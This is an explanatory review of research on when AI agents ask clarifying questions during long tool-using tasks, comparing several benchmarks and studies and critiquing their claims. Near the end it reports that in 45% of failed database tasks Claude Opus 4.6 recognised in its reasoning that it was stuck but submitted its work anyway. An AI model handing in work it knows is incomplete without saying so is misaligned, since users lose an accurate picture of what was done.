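In the shopping game, the agent only asks questions until it names an object, so it loses nothing by waiting a turn to ask. Agents that use software tools act between questions. If an agent has spent 30 steps building a report on calendar quarters, learning that the user meant fiscal quarters helps less than it would have at the start. In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly such answers become less useful by giving agents missing information at set points in a task.

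### Tasks with a detail missing

The tasks came from a collection published in February 2026. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took complete instructions for long tasks and deleted one or two details from each. They distinguish four kinds of missing information:

- Goal: what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" doesn't give the audience or the length.
- Constraint: the rules or limits. "Book a reasonable flight" doesn't give a budget.
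- Input: where to find the data. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the dataset.
- Context: background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" doesn't explain which team.

Agents then tried each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues classed the missing detail as critical if the agents always failed and benign if they reliably worked it out.

The 285 shortened tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with many different tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). On MCP-Atlas, five models solved an average of 96% of the complete tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 44% of the shortened ones. Giving the models a tool for asking a simulated user questions raised success on the shortened tasks to 73%. The tool helped less on the other two benchmarks, raising success from 30% to 37%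 on the office tasks and from 73% to 79% on the code repairs.

### Supplying the answer at different points

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of these shortened tasks. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. For each model and task, the experiment went as follows:

1. The agent does the task three times with complete instructions. The average number of actions sets the task's length.
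2. The agent starts again with the shortened instructions and no way to ask questions.
3. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, a message from the user supplies the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."
4. The agent gets three attempts for each of these points, and the task counts as solved if one succeeds.

For comparison, the agent also tried the task without ever getting the detail.

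Gulati and colleagues expected an answer's value to fall as the agent acts on guesses. If $C_d(t)$ is the fraction of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing detail $d$, they propose that

$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big),$$

where VOI is the value of the information. If three of the first four actions depended on the detail, at most a quarter of the original value would remain. They predicted that goal information would lose its value fastest, because the goal affects nearly every action, while an agent can often find an input by exploring.

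The table shows the percentage of cases solved, where a case is one task attempted by one model.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Cases | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
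| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

The effect is clearest for goal information on MCP-Atlas. At the 10% point, this information helped almost as much as complete instructions. By 30% most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% all of it was. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but the instructions didn't name a format, and the models chose JSON. When the message asking for CSV came halfway through, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions.

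Gulati and colleagues' figures barely support their conclusion that input information keeps its value until about halfway through a task. On MCP-Atlas, its benefit fell from 13 percentage points at 10% of the way through to 3 points, or about one case out of 28, at 30%. The benefit of goal information fell at much the same rate, from 38 points to 10. On SWE-Bench Pro, the predicted order is reversed, since goal information still added 25 points at 90% of the way through, while input information added 12.

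The paper's abstract also states that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro, every late answer in the table was better than none. The largest drop below the no-answer level, for inputs on MCP-Atlas at the 90% point, amounts to about two cases. The formula may be too pessimistic because it treats earlier actions as impossible to undo. A sent email can't be undone, but an agent can usually rewrite code. Some code repairs also took only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five messages came at the same moment, which flattens the curves.

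The other results are less informative. Constraint information made no difference on MCP-Atlas even when the agent had it from the start, and no agent solved any of the constraint tasks in TheAgentCompany. There were too few context tasks to draw conclusions. In a statistical test, late information was significantly better than none only for critical goals and constraints, and only up to the 30% point.

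Delay wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of pre-message actions that didn't appear in the runs with complete instructions rose from 0% when the message came at the 10% point to 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. This is an upper limit on the wasted work, because exploration can be useful even if a better-informed agent wouldn't have needed it.

Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing effects are a property of the tasks, because the models' results were strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany). But the results would also be correlated if some tasks were harder than others regardless of timing. The correlation was highest on the benchmark where timing mattered least, which suggests that difficulty is the better explanation.

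### When agents ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues studied when agents ask questions without a set schedule. They gave three models a tool for questioning a simulated user and ran each model through 100 sessions on shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany.

| Model (May 2026 study) | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% |
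| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

The agents chose when to ask, but their instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to get it. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is a strange label for a model that asked in about half of its sessions when every task was missing information.

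The average first question came long after the point when goal information helped most on MCP-Atlas. However, the sessions used office tasks, where the timing of goal information had no reliable effect, so they don't show that asking earlier would have helped. The percentages also differ, because those in the experiment are based on the length of a run with complete instructions, while those in the sessions are based on the length of the session. If an agent in a session asks on its second action and gives up after its fourth, its question counts as coming at 50%.

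Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, a difference of only eight sessions. Yet GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but caution that the models differ in other ways too.

How often models ask depends heavily on the set-up. In February 2026, Pu and colleagues found that on the larger set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On code repairs, the rates were 81%, 11% and 0%, in the same order. GPT-5.2 benefited most on the repairs, where its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude's stayed at 79%.

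A sentence about the user can also change how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details. The extra questions helped, since being able to ask raised the average share of each task completed by 26 percentage points with the waiting user and 17 with the executive.

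### Newer models and developers' policies

Models released since then still fail to ask for many missing details. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tested four models on database queries and code repairs. Human annotators hid three to five necessary details in each task, and the agents could ask a simulated person for them. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14% of the missing details, GPT-5.4 for 23%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 61%. The models solved 86% to 91% of these tasks when given all the details, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask.

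In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that agents built on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when the inputs or other working details were missing, and 4.9% when a restriction was missing. Across all types of missing information, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs when one program ran it as an agent and 3.0% when another did.

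The agents got no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because the agents rarely asked about restrictions. Huang and colleagues recommend asking before any action that depends on the missing information, but they didn't test this advice or measure when the agents asked.

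Developers say little about when during a task a model should ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) says the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. Neither this nor OpenAI's October 2025 instruction to ask "as appropriate" specifies a point in the task.

Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code, in real use. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A Claude model classified the interactions, and Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

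### What timing adds to an uncertainty threshold

Before every action, the agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) rates how incomplete the request seems. It uses the same threshold for asking a question at the first step as at the twentieth, although an answer may be worth much less by then.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that its goal is missing a detail. Based on the MCP-Atlas results, asking 10% of the way through the task would raise its chance of success by about $0.38q$, and asking at the midpoint would raise it by about $0.04q$. If the burden on the user is equivalent to 0.05 of a solved task, the agent should ask early whenever $q$ is above 0.13, but never at the midpoint. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss many useful early questions and trigger late ones that aren't worth the burden. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer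 about the goal still added 21 points at the midpoint, so for the same burden the agent should ask then if $q$ is above 0.24.

A lower threshold for asking at the start helps only if the agent's uncertainty is already visible, and it might not become visible until the best moment to ask has passed. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, so their data can't confirm this.

Trinh and colleagues provide some support. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the text of the database tasks but not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The word is plainly vague, but the agent can't tell whether the database defines it until it looks. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the text. But the researchers deliberately chose gaps that emerge during the work,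 so the result doesn't show how common such gaps are.

Pu and colleagues created gaps by deleting details from the instructions, so many of the gaps should be visible from the start. If an agent asks about one of these halfway through, the cause may be its habits rather than a late rise in uncertainty. Agents can also identify a problem without asking about it. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do what the user wanted on the database tasks, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A threshold could help by triggering a question when an agent recognizes that it is stuck.

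Timing may also be a smaller problem than how the questions are written. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in attempts where the agent asked questions. For each agent model tested, it found timing problems in at most 4% of these attempts but poorly written questions in 45% to 97%, often because the agent had asked several things at once. The attempts don't show what an earlier question would have achieved, so this method may have missed some timing problems.

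An agent shouldn't ask everything at the start either, because it can often find the missing information itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a feature that retries failed payments, unaware that most payments that timed out had gone through. The payment records show this, so the agent should read them before writing code that could charge customers twice.

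An agent can therefore gather information first without losing much, as long as it asks before acting on a guess. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, an agent had to set up a shared folder without knowing what permissions it should have. It listed its tools, read the policy and then asked. The question would seem late by step count, but the agent had not yet created or changed anything, so it had nothing to undo.

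Making agents plan first might lead them to ask questions earlier, but there is little evidence that this improves results. When Pu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write a plan before starting the office tasks, it asked in 80% of attempts, compared with 68% to 73% under three other strategies. It solved about 37% of the tasks, slightly fewer than under the other strategies.

Training could also target timing. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about code repairs. But the reward for a useful question was the same whether the agent asked it before writing any code or after finishing. *CONTRA*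 (2026), a method for choosing questions in coding tasks, uses a score that gives important questions less credit the later they are asked. A discount based only on the turn would still penalise an agent for reading the records before it asks.
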